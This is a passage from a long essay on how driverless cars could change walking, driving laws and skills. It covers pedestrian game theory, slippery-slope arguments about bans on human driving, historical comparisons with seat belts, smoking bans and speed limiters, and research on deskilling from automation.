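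If a car always stops, only the right-hand column applies. The walker then loses 5 seconds by waiting and nothing by stepping out, so she steps out every time.

No car is certain to stop, but a small difference in reliability can change what the walker does. Suppose she would give up 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to avoid being hit. Stepping out to save 20 seconds is then worthwhile only if the chance of the car failing to stop is below 1 in 500,000. She should therefore wait if one human driver in 10,000 is drunk or looking at a phone, but she can cross in front of a self-driving car that fails to stop once in a million times.

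This works only if the car has room to brake and the walker can tell it is driverless. Real people may also not calculate like this. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that drivers and pedestrians did not behave as the standard solution to such games predicts.

Engineers could also design a car that doesn't always give way. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this with 27 volunteers, who each crossed the path of a small driverless vehicle 20 times. When a volunteer and the vehicle were about to meet, the software chose full or half speed partly at random, with half speed becoming more likely as they got closer. The volunteers could therefore never be sure the vehicle would yield. They went first in 57% of the contested situations, and the vehicle in 43%.

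The volunteers acted as if a collision were only about as bad as a three-second delay. That isn't surprising, since the vehicle moved at less than half a mile per hour and a person on board could stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle so close, and that such discomfort might be enough to make people give way even when they are in no real danger.

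If a car hit a pedestrian after its software had decided at random not to slow down, the company might struggle to defend itself in court, because that decision alone would be strong evidence against it. Maclean's *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* points out that manufacturers who accept liability for crashes have a strong reason to avoid any contact with people on foot.

### Three futures

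Millard-Ball sees three ways this could turn out. In the first, walkers dominate. They cross wherever they want, children play basketball in residential streets, and cars crawl through city centres or drop their passengers at the edge. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares riding in one of these cars to driving among "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Some people would then find it quicker to walk. This outcome, the opposite of step 4, would result from the same caution that makes the cars safe.

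In the second scenario, the authorities keep pedestrians out of the way of traffic. They remove crosswalks, fine more people for jaywalking and put up fences to "corral" pedestrians, as mid-twentieth-century planners did, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*. Walking would stay legal, but many trips would take longer. Suppose the technician has sold her car and lives opposite a shop. If her street is fenced, with a crossing every 400 metres, and she lives halfway between two crossings, she has to walk an extra 400 metres each way, which takes nearly five minutes.

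Fines require less construction than physical barriers, but people must expect to pay them. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist who meets a driverless car at a crossing. Under ordinary rules, the car's best choice is to stop, whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides across. When the rules give the car priority and fine the cyclist 15 points for crossing in front of it, the cyclist waits and the car goes.

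But they assumed that the cyclist would always have to pay the fine. In their model, riding across in front of a stopping car is worth 20 points before the fine, and waiting is worth 15 under the new rules. If the car is sure to stop, the fine deters the cyclist only when the chance of paying it is above one in three, and police have never caught close to a third of jaywalkers.

Driverless cars could change that, since they film everything around them. In *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, Brad Templeton, who has worked on driverless cars at Google, suggests that passengers could send in videos of people who force their cars to stop. An enforcement agency might then use facial recognition to find repeat offenders. Templeton thinks this would be less Orwellian than other methods because it would rely on complaints from citizens. But that would hardly reassure the people identified,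 and a city that already had the videos could easily start searching them without waiting for complaints.

In the third future, driverless cars are so slow in town that people keep driving themselves. A human driver can still get walkers to give way, because they can't be sure that she will stop. If the technician could get to work in 20 minutes by driving but in 30 by robotaxi, she would have a good reason to keep her car. A city would probably not want to preserve this advantage, since it would come from walkers being slightly afraid of her.

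Millard-Ball doesn't expect any of the three outcomes to prevail completely. A city could easily have all of them at once, with people strolling across the old centre, fences along the main roads and human drivers in the suburbs.

### Could everyone ride instead?

The most direct way driverless cars could lead to limits on walking is by giving pedestrians another way to travel. The usual objection to banning pedestrians from a road is that many of them have no alternative, since children can't drive and some adults are too poor, old or ill to. Cheap robotaxis would weaken this objection because they could carry nearly anyone. A city might then say it was only asking people to make the trip more safely.

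Templeton makes a milder version of the argument, saying that most pedestrians will be in a car or bus later the same day, so they don't want roads where anyone can stop traffic. Templeton concludes that a balance is needed between pedestrians and cars, and would treat quiet streets differently from busy ones.

The argument has several problems as a case for much stronger limits. One is that walking is free. Someone who walks half a mile to a shop and back every day would pay about $480 a year to ride instead, even at McKinsey's hoped-for fare of $1.32 a mile, and nearly $1,700 at Waymo's current San Francisco fares. The walk takes about ten minutes each way, so after waiting for a car she might not save much time either.

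Very short trips are worse. Nobody wants to call a car to cross the road, and every ride begins and ends with some walking.

Moving walkers into cars would also fill the roads. The National Association of City Transportation Officials, which represents American city transport departments, estimates that a lane of ordinary traffic carries 600 to 1,600 people an hour, while a pavement of the same width can carry 9,000. Larger shared vehicles would help, but robotaxis could never carry everyone who walks on a busy shopping street, so a city that restricted walking there to speed up traffic would probably slow it down. The argument for restricting walking is more plausible on a fast suburban road, where few people walk and crossing is already dangerous.

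### Asking walkers to adapt

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Its sensors had detected her, but the software seems to have dismissed her as a false alarm. Some months later the Los Angeles Times asked Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whose fund had invested in the driverless-car company Drive.AI, about people who cross unpredictably. "Please be lawful and please be considerate," he said, arguing that people have always adapted to new kinds of transport, for example by learning not to stand in front of trains.

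The comparison with trains did little to persuade critics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied that if cars are safe only when people are kept away from them, they offer nothing that trains don't already. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the industry had promised to end traffic deaths, but now seemed to promise this only if everybody else changed their behaviour. Uber and Waymo both told the newspaper that they wanted cars that could cope with the world as it is.

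Ng was asking for courtesy rather than a new law, and some of the request is reasonable, because no car can stop instantly for someone who runs out from behind a parked van. But like the car clubs in the 1920s, Ng would have placed the burden on walkers, and just when a machine had failed to recognise one.

Brooks had raised a different worry in a blog post the year before. On the residential streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, walkers and drivers settle who goes first with glances and small gestures. Brooks feared that driverless cars couldn't do this, and would have to drive so cautiously that people would pretend to step off the kerb for fun. At a busy crossing, a car might be stuck for hours. Owners could make things worse by sending empty cars round the block while they shopped. He thought people would come to despise the cars, and cities would restrict them to places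 with no walkers or where walkers were already well separated from traffic.

If Brooks was right, the public would restrict the machines before it restricted walkers. That has been too pessimistic about the cars so far, since Waymo's cars share ordinary streets in San Francisco with people on foot. But Brooks was right that people would tease the cars. By 2018 people were stepping in front of Waymo's cars, moving away and stepping back again. In 2024 two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo to ask the woman inside for her phone number, and the car stayed where it was. A passenger like her might well want the law to stop people from blocking cars, but a law against harassment would do that without restricting anyone who was just crossing the road.

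Another way to make walkers predictable is to have them carry beacons. Brooks quotes a Newsweek article that suggested, partly as a joke, that phones could signal to nearby cars whether someone was a child, an elderly person or a cyclist. The cars could use this to decide whom to save in a crash. Brooks replied that no bank robber would set their phone to identify them as one. Car and bicycle companies have worked on a more sensible version, in which a transmitter alerts cars to a cyclist's presence.

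A transmitter could save someone whom a car's cameras can't see, but carrying one could go from optional to expected. If most cyclists carried one, an insurer might argue that a cyclist without one was partly to blame for being hit, just as the van owner's lawyer blamed the technician for steering. This would be practical exclusion on a small scale, and it would affect people who can't afford a phone or have let the battery run down. Cities have little reason to press people to carry transmitters now, because today's driverless cars have to detect people without them anyway.

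### What cities have done since

So far, the law has become less strict about walking. Since January 2023, police in California may stop someone for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. A New York City law that took effect in February 2025 legalised crossing outside crosswalks and against the signal. Supporters of both changes pointed out that police had mostly fined Black and Latino people. Neither change had much to do with driverless cars, but California's came while robotaxis were spreading through San Francisco, where a company that wanted stricter rules for walkers would have had the most to gain.

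Millard-Ball suggests shared streets modeled on the Dutch woonerf, where pedestrians have priority over the whole roadway. These become more practical when most cars can be trusted to stop. The National Association of City Transportation Officials has also argued that driverless cars should make it easier for people to cross where they like.

Waymo's safety record also removes one motive for new restrictions. Its cars achieved their 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians without fences or beacons, among people who jaywalk, stare at their phones and occasionally play pranks. If the cars had needed better-behaved pedestrians, the companies would have had a reason to lobby for restrictions, as their predecessors did. The time their cars lose to pedestrians may still give them a reason. Waymo has already made its cars drive more assertively, which can recover some of that time without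 a change in the law.

Walkers may have more to fear from machines on the pavement. Delivery robots, most of them the size of a large cool box, now carry meals in many American cities. A 2020 Pennsylvania law classes them as pedestrians and allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds unloaded and travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas, about four times walking pace. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh said that a robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get off the road, leaving her in the street as the traffic light changed.

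Cities have responded by restricting the robots. San Francisco limited them tightly in 2017, Toronto banned them from pavements in 2021, and in late 2025 a petition in Chicago called for a halt to the city's trial. These disputes test step 4 more directly than anything on the road does, because the robots compete with walkers for the same space. In these cities, officials and residents have mostly sided with walkers.

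### Why the case against driving doesn't carry over

The moral argument for banning manual driving starts from the danger that drivers pose to other people, and walkers pose very little. A 70-kilogram person walking at a normal pace has about 70 joules of kinetic energy, while a typical car at 30 mph has about 160,000, more than two thousand times as much. Sparrow and Howard's first premise also favors walkers, since it allows people to risk their own lives.

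A walker can still hurt someone indirectly. If she steps into the road and a car brakes hard, the car behind may run into it, and passengers without seat belts may be thrown forward. Millard-Ball says that most early collisions involving Google's driverless cars happened roughly this way, with surprised human drivers running into cars that had stopped for a pedestrian. This danger should shrink as more cars drive themselves, because machines rarely run into the car in front. Improvements in the machines therefore weaken this case for restricting walkers, even though they strengthen the case for restricting human drivers.

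A restriction would therefore have to be justified by the walker's own safety or by the flow of traffic. The safety argument is open to the German Ethics Commission's objection that the state should not treat adults like children, and it weakens as cars get better at avoiding pedestrians. It still has some force for young children, whom most parents would want to keep off a busy road anyway.

Traffic flow is a legitimate reason for some rules, since it already justifies traffic lights. Suppose a walker saves 20 seconds by stepping out, and each car she stops loses 10. If she stops three cars with one person in each, they lose 30 seconds in total, so it would be better if she waited. If she stops only one of them, it would be better if she crossed. An empty car has no passengers to delay, though someone may be waiting for it further on.

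This reasoning supports a signal at a busy junction, and perhaps a fence beside a very fast road. It can't support a general restriction on walking, because most streets have few cars to delay most of the time. It also gives a walker's time the same value as a passenger's, which street designers have often failed to do.

The danger may be greatest while driverless cars and human drivers share the road. If walkers learn that driverless cars always stop, some will step out in front of one and be hit by a human driver in the next lane. A city could prevent this by fencing in walkers or by keeping human drivers off the street. If its aim is to reduce the danger that people impose on others, it should restrict drivers first.

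## Whether each step makes the next more likely

The five steps, from safer machines to people taking less part in daily life, make up a slippery-slope argument. This is the claim that a first step, acceptable in itself, makes a later, unacceptable one more likely. Few people object to a car that crashes less. Those who resist driverless cars on these grounds worry about what other people will do once the cars are common.

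### When the argument is sound

Some slippery-slope arguments are sound, although logic textbooks usually class such arguments as fallacies. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2015) gives the example of a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin. Each dose makes the next harder to refuse. She can stop at first but not later, and nobody can tell her in advance which dose will be the last she takes freely. For Walton, a real slippery slope needs both this grey zone, in which people lose control without noticing, and something that pushes them along.

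Many arguments don't explain how the first step would lead to the last. When Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people in 2015, opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. The Economist replied that approving one procedure doesn't automatically mean approving others. Walton thinks this reply was good enough, because the opponents hadn't explained how the first approval would lead to designer babies. A different mistake is to argue that because no exact number of grains makes a heap, a heap is no different from a single grain. It is the same mistake to say that a harder licence test is as bad as a ban because nobody knows where to draw the line.

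By Walton's standard, practical exclusion is a better example of a slippery slope than legal exclusion. A parliament that allows driverless cars would need another vote to ban human drivers, and could refuse. Walton calls a clear stopping point like this a "bright line". There is no such line when car parks and garages close. In the imaginary town of 100 other drivers, the technician was better off driving until just over half of them had switched, and none of them could have known whose switch would make driving the worse choice for the technician.

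Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, doubts that every slippery slope involves vagueness. Driving supports that doubt, since voters can approve a new restriction even when everyone sees clearly how it differs from the existing rules.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a broader definition. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), he argues that we should worry whenever a decision we like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one we oppose. He is less concerned with whether anyone could draw a line between the two decisions than with whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw it there. He describes several ways the first decision could help bring about the second.

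### How one step could lead to another

The first step may make the second more likely by making it cheaper. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras on their streets, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose also that 30% of each group that wants cameras would vote against them because of the cost. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42% of the vote and fail, but one for plain cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, all of the 60% can vote to add face recognition. The voters who wanted only plain cameras would then have helped bring about what they most opposed, even though nobody's views on privacy had changed.

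Cheap robotaxis could also make a ban on driving more likely. A ban today would leave most Americans stranded, so even voters who think people drive too dangerously have a good reason to oppose it. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the essay in The Argument, expects a smaller change of this kind: courts will take licences from drunk drivers more readily.

A ban on driving by hand could also become easier to enforce. Volokh points out that police can't search every home for guns, but with a gun register they know where to look. Insurers that charge less when a car drives itself need to know whether a person or the car was driving, and a government could use their records to find people who still drove by hand.

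If cheaper robotaxis were making people more willing to restrict driving, judges in cities with cheap robotaxis would start revoking more licences than judges elsewhere. Support for a ban on human driving would also rise as fares fell, even among people who thought driving was no more dangerous than before.

Laws can change attitudes too. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may assume it is dangerous because Congress banned it, which Volokh considers a reasonable shortcut for busy people. If a large city closed its centre to human drivers, people elsewhere might assume that experts had found human driving too dangerous. An earlier measure can also make a later one look moderate. In an experiment Volokh describes, people split evenly over whether a cheap camera or a mid-range one was the better deal. When the choice included an expensive camera, they preferred the mid-range one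 to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. After a ban on new cars with steering wheels, closing city centres to existing ones might seem like a sensible compromise.

Volokh expects attitudes to shift most on complicated subjects that people don't feel strongly about. The technician has driven for twenty years and has her own opinion, but a teenager who has never driven might be easier to influence. Researchers could survey the same people before and after a restriction begins, and compare them with people in a similar city that has no restriction. If support for such restrictions rose equally in both cities, the cause would be something else, such as better safety figures.

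Some changes pass because each seems too small to fight over. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters wouldn't care much, so a committed minority could win this ban and then another. The mayor of Stockton, California, told ABC News that gun control "does have to go one step at a time". For drivers, the steps might be a lane for driverless cars, a harder driving test and fewer parking spaces. If such measures passed with little notice where polls showed that voters would have rejected them as a package, that would be evidence of this mechanism.

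Drivers tend to notice small changes, though. New York's charge for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan began in January 2025, almost 18 years after a mayor first proposed one and after several lawsuits.

The first step can also change which side has a majority. Volokh imagines that half of voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 47.5% of the vote. If a time-consuming training requirement then reduces gun owners to 40% of voters, the ban wins with 53%, although neither group has changed its views.

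In an invented example about driving, the shift would have to be much larger. Suppose 85% of drivers oppose a ban on driving and 60% of non-drivers support it. If drivers are 90% of voters, about four in five voters oppose the ban. It could pass only if drivers fell to 22% of voters. But if cheap rides and new attitudes also reduced opposition among drivers to 60%, the ban could pass as soon as drivers were in the minority. Either change alone might have little effect.

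To see whether power is shifting, researchers could check whether fewer teenagers get licences in cities with robotaxis, and whether those without licences vote differently from drivers of the same age. They could also search lobbying records for requests by robotaxi companies to limit human drivers. So far, these companies have mostly lobbied for permission to operate.

Volokh also describes other mechanisms. Some people who opposed a law will want the police to enforce it strictly once it exists, because they dislike seeing laws ignored. A movement that wins one vote also looks stronger, so legislators may be more willing to support its next proposal.

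The first step can also make the second less likely. If the most dangerous drivers are the first to switch to driverless cars, banning the rest from driving will save fewer lives.

### The arithmetic of five steps

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening and none affects the others, the chance that all five happen is about 17% (0.7⁵). Other assumptions give very different answers.

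| Assumption | Chance of all five steps |
|---|---|
| Each step has a 70% chance, independently | 17% |
| The first step has a 70% chance, and each later one has a 90% chance if the one before it happens | 46% |
| Machines are equally likely to turn out excellent, giving each step a 95% chance, or mediocre, giving each a 45% chance | 40% |
| Four steps have a 90% chance and one has a 10% chance, independently | 7% |

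Only the second row describes a slippery slope. In the third row, each step still has a 70% chance overall, but no step causes another. The steps tend to happen together because they all depend on how good the machines are. A law that kept driving affordable would make a ban less likely if the second row is right, but would not change the chance of a ban if the third is right.

The last row shows how much one weak step matters. The step from restricting driving to restricting walking may be weak, because better machines leave less reason to restrict walkers.

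People are bad at judging chances like these. In experiments that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people could bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although it wins 48% of the time and the first wins 50%. People also underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once in several tries.

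People who believe in the chain tend to make the first mistake of thinking the whole story is likely because each step sounds likely. Adding detail makes the story more convincing but less probable.

Sceptics can make the second mistake, because there is more than one way to push people out of driving. If machines become safer and cheaper, either prices or the law could be enough. If each step has an independent 70% chance, the probability of step 1 and at least one of steps 2 and 3 is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 64%. Sceptics can also make any story look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. Ten independent steps at 70% each have less than a 3% chance of all happening, but splitting a step in two doesn't make it any less likely, so each half should get a higher probability than the whole.

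Volokh suspects that sceptics also assume voters are well informed and have settled preferences. If that were true, slippery slopes would be rare, because a proposal that was unpopular before the first step would still be unpopular after it.

### Seat belts, smoking and speed limiters

American regulators required carmakers to fit seat belts from 1968, 16 years before the first state made adults wear them. Belt laws then spread quickly, partly because carmakers lobbied hard for them. In July 1984 the federal government had ordered the companies to install airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws.

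Many early seat belt laws let police fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else. Most states later removed this limit, a small change of the kind Volokh describes. About one American in seven wore a belt in 1984, and more than nine in ten do now.

Motorcycle helmet laws, by contrast, became looser. By 1975 nearly every state required all riders to wear helmets, because Congress had threatened to withhold highway funds from states that didn't. Congress withdrew the threat in 1976, and about half the states soon repealed or weakened their laws. Fewer than twenty states now require all riders to wear helmets.

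Smoking bans look more like a slippery slope. In 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that a restriction on cigarette machines would lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the same health commission banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh's article ends with newspaper reports of the two events, but their order doesn't show that the first caused the second. California had already banned smoking in restaurants and bars, and evidence about the harm of second-hand smoke was growing, so Princeton might have banned it anyway.

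The case that the bans changed attitudes is stronger. Volokh's 2002 draft of *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* calls them a classic example of laws that strengthen a social norm even when officials rarely punish anyone. Smokers were also becoming a smaller share of potential voters, falling from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to about a quarter in the early 1990s, before most of the bans on smoking in bars and restaurants. But adults can still buy cigarettes. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 to stop anyone born after 2008 from ever buying tobacco legally, but a new government repealed it before it took effect.

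Speed limiters have met more resistance. Since July 2024 every new car in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and helps the driver keep to it. But according to GB News' *Driving law changes introducing EU speed limiters to all new cars*, drivers can override it by pressing the accelerator. Only lorries, buses and heavier vans must have devices that cap their speed.

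The European Commission wants to loosen some of the rules. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, describes the plans in *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026). In December 2025 the Commission proposed a ten-year freeze on new safety requirements for small electric cars. These cars would keep speed assistance but wouldn't need any improved version the EU later required. The Commission also proposed exempting some electric vans from the 90 km/h cap, because their heavy batteries put them in a stricter class than diesel vans that do similar work.

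The EESC, an EU advisory committee, warns in *Exemption for N2 electric vehicles from speed-limiter requirements* that simplifying rules should not reduce safety. In May 2026, ETSC (2026) complained of a "deregulatory trend". It wants the EU to use its 2027 review of the rules to make speed assistance more accurate and effective.

American rules are weaker. The federal government doesn't require speed assistance in cars, and in 2025 it withdrew a nine-year-old proposal to limit the speed of heavy lorries. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required new cars merely to warn people driving more than 10 mph over the limit. Some states target dangerous drivers instead. Since July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order speed limiters for people convicted of reckless driving, and Washington state will start a similar programme in 2029.

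Speed limiters have met more resistance than seat belts, even though speeding kills other people and a belt mainly protects its wearer. The size of the burden explains this better than danger to others does. Wearing a belt is little trouble and a smoker can step outside, but a limiter that nobody can override affects how people drive on every trip. Smoking bans also restricted a minority, whereas limiters would restrict most voters. Carmakers lobbied for belt laws, but in Europe they have asked for slower changes to safety rules.

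A ban on driving would now face the same obstacles as speed limiters, but larger ones. It would be more like a smoking ban if most people had given up driving and the rest could still drive somewhere else. Robotaxi companies might then have as much reason to support it as carmakers had to support seat belt laws in 1984.

### The thin end of the wedge

Not every reader who commented in The Argument was reassured by Piper's promise that drivers could keep their trucks. One listed similar fears, such as that zoning reform means banning single-family homes or that help for electric cars means confiscating petrol ones, and thought most of them were unfounded. Another had heard all their life that the government was coming for guns, alcohol and gas stoves, which are all still available.

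On the other side, a reader who valued driving thought driverless cars might be the "thin end of a wedge for a ban" on driving. The reader replied that guns and gas stoves were still legal because people had fought to keep them. For example, when a federal safety official said a ban on gas stoves was possible, the backlash ended the idea.

If that is right, a prediction that fails may still have been reasonable, because the warning may have prevented the ban. But this reasoning makes the fear impossible to refute, since people who hold it can claim to have been right whether or not a ban follows. Both sides listed cases that supported their view and did not count cases systematically.

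Some people want the ban that the reader feared. Another commenter on the same essay wrote that once driverless cars were widespread, banning human drivers would be rational, at least in busy areas. Philosophers such as Sparrow and Howard have published long arguments for the same view.

Most voters can't estimate how likely one law is to lead to another, but they can see who supports it. Volokh therefore thinks it can be reasonable to oppose even a modest proposal if its backers also want a drastic one, unless the modest one is clearly very good. He calls this the "ad hominem heuristic". Each call for a ban on human driving gives drivers another reason to oppose driverless cars on these grounds.

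The heuristic can mislead drivers who treat all supporters of driverless cars as a single movement. Sparrow and Howard don't run Waymo, and Piper opposes a general ban. But Piper can't commit anyone else to that position, and people who vote to allow the cars can't control what others vote for later.

Fear of a ban could therefore keep driverless cars out of a city even if most residents would welcome them on their own merits. Volokh calls this the "slippery slope inefficiency" and suggests ways to avoid it, such as a constitutional right that rules out the feared result, or a deal that gives each side something it wants.

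One reader proposed such a deal. Before driverless cars became widespread, a law would permanently protect the right to drive on all public roads and forbid tolls and registration fees designed to push human drivers off them. The reader who had mentioned gas stoves argued that people who didn't mean to ban human drivers should lose nothing by protecting them.

A law protecting human driving would have drawbacks, because a city could no longer close a dangerous street to human drivers, and courts would have to decide which tolls were meant to push drivers out. A later legislature could also repeal the law. A constitutional amendment would protect drivers much more securely, but it would normally need approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

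## What people would lose and gain

Suppose the technician has stopped driving, for whatever reason. According to step 5, she now takes less part in daily life, which could mean at least four things: she no longer does the activity herself, she loses the skill, she has less say over how streets and other shared spaces work, or other people stop needing her. Some of these can happen without others.

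| | Drives | Can drive | Has a say over the streets | Others need them to drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technician, a month after selling her car | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A taxi driver who has lost his customers to robotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An immigrant who drives a bus but can't vote | Yes | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| A blind woman on the city's transport committee | No | No | Yes | No |

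The last column is easy to overlook. Say the technician used to drive her mother to a clinic every other week. Her mother now takes a robotaxi and likes not having to ask anyone, and the technician has a free afternoon. But they used to talk in the car. The technician could still go along, though people often skip a trip when nobody needs them there.

### Crawford's defence of driving

Matthew Crawford, a philosopher who has also run a motorcycle repair shop, defends driving in *Why We Drive* (2020). He objects to trading competence for safety and convenience, not to technology in general.

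One possible loss is skill. Front Porch Republic's *Cultivating the Skills that Freedom Requires in Matthew Crawford’s Why We Drive* (2020) quotes Crawford on our "animal genius for learning about the world by acting directly on it". He thinks people who have no chance to use this ability become dispirited and then incompetent. According to The New Atlantis' *The End of History and the Fast Man*, he also worries that driver aids will lead people to listen for the alarm instead of watching the road, so that engineers who assume drivers are incompetent end up making them incompetent.

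Crawford also thinks technology companies want the attention that people now give to the road. Daramus (2021), in *Book Review*, finds this very plausible, since an hour's commute is worth a lot to anyone who sells advertising. Crawford imagines a car that sets off only after its passenger has watched a few commercials, or that detours past a shop with a special offer.

Crawford's most unusual argument is about trust. Nazi Germany abolished speed limits in the 1930s but had brought them back by 1939. Crawford concludes, as quoted in UnHerd's *The case for taking more risks* (2020), that "a traffic community cannot be created by fiat". Drivers have to learn restraint and recognise it in each other, which Germans managed after the war. He connects this to politics, arguing in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books that a people worthy of democracy must consist of individuals who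 can govern their own behaviour and have earned each other's trust.

This argument is more convincing about roads than about democracy. Most households in Manhattan have no car, yet people there don't seem worse at governing themselves than people in Houston. Drivers do cooperate remarkably well, though. At the national death rate, about one person is killed each year for every 8,500 cars driven an average distance. That is a good reason to respect human drivers, but a machine can still be safer.

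Many people find driving a chore, an objection Freddie Sayers raised with Crawford in an interview for UnHerd. Crawford had just said that most people in Pew's polls would rather drive themselves than use driverless cars. But people who distrust an unfamiliar machine don't necessarily enjoy driving, and they may change their minds after a few rides. If the technician commutes 20 minutes each way, 230 days a year, a robotaxi would give her about 150 hours a year to read. She may prefer reading to driving, and Crawford would need a strong reason to tell her she is wrong.

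His best reason resembles the French ethics committee's concern about who controls a car. He asks whether we want the freedom to move about to depend on the competence of large organisations. It already depends on them to some extent, since the technician can't refine her own petrol or mend the road. But a robotaxi company, unlike an oil company, knows where she is going and could refuse the trip.

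Driving is harder to replace as a skill than it looks, because people can practise it on the way to work. A former driver can take up woodwork, which probably demands more skill than her commute did, but she would have to find the time. Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, argues that people have never practised any skill more than driving.

### What happens to unused skills

Much of the research on automation and lost skill goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories and flight decks. It considers operators who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. A practised operator can change a setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long period of only watching, the practised operator may perform like a beginner. He then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls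 for more skill than usual.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noted that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. She also reported a concern that the people monitoring automatic systems in 1983 had mostly started as manual operators, and their successors would never have had the same practice. The skill mattered to the operators too. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched to manual control.

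On the road, Bainbridge's problem mainly affects people who are supposed to take over from the car. Bangor University applies it to the safety drivers in the 15 cars Uber started its London service with. As the cars improve, these drivers get less practice for the emergencies they are there to handle. A passenger in a fully driverless car never has to take over, so she endangers nobody by forgetting how to drive.

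Some of the best measurements of skill loss come from airline pilots. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The comparison can't separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often, but someone who switches to robotaxis would lose practice either way.

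Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. If driving is similar, the technician might still steer and brake well after a year of riding in robotaxis, but be slower to notice that the van ahead is about to stop.

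The evidence from medicine is less clear. In Poland and Norway, researchers studied doctors who used AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared how often the same doctors found growths without the AI, before and after they had worked with it.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What the doctors had to find | An adenoma, which can turn into cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
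| Success before using AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Success afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

The Polish result is a fall of about a fifth. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats it as a signal that needs confirmation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several criticisms of it, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

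*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the Norwegian trial, found no significant change. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people work unaided again. Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better later, though the study included only six doctors.

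These doctors all kept doing colonoscopies. The AI marked possible growths while they did everything else, so their experience is closer to driving with assistance features than to riding in a robotaxi.

The evidence about drivers themselves is mostly testimony. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, some Tesla owners described feeling frightened or out of control in ordinary cars. One said, "I used to be very comfortable driving on my own." This owner was describing a loss of confidence, and the interviewers didn't test whether the owner's driving had got worse.

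### Whether people could go back

Losing a skill to a machine can make people more dependent on that machine. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people can't take over when the machine fails, so they rely on it even more. Someone who has forgotten how to drive can ask another person for help, but the loss is more serious if nobody remembers how. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes this distinction between a doctor who loses a skill and a profession that loses it.

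Hancock expects each generation to grow up with less experience of driving, until most people have forgotten how and only enthusiasts still do it, as hobbyists now run steam trains. Suppose 500,000 of a city's million adults have never learned to drive, and then robotaxi fares double or a software fault stops the fleet for months. If each learner needs 40 hours of lessons, and the city's 200 remaining instructors can each teach 1,500 hours a year, teaching everyone would take about 67 years.

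But the other 500,000 adults can still drive, and each could teach a friend or relative in a few months of weekends. Driving is a much easier skill to recover than surgery. The learners would also need cars with steering wheels, somewhere to park and a nearby garage, and these would take longer to bring back. So lost skill would delay a return to driving, but it probably wouldn't be the main obstacle until very few drivers were left.

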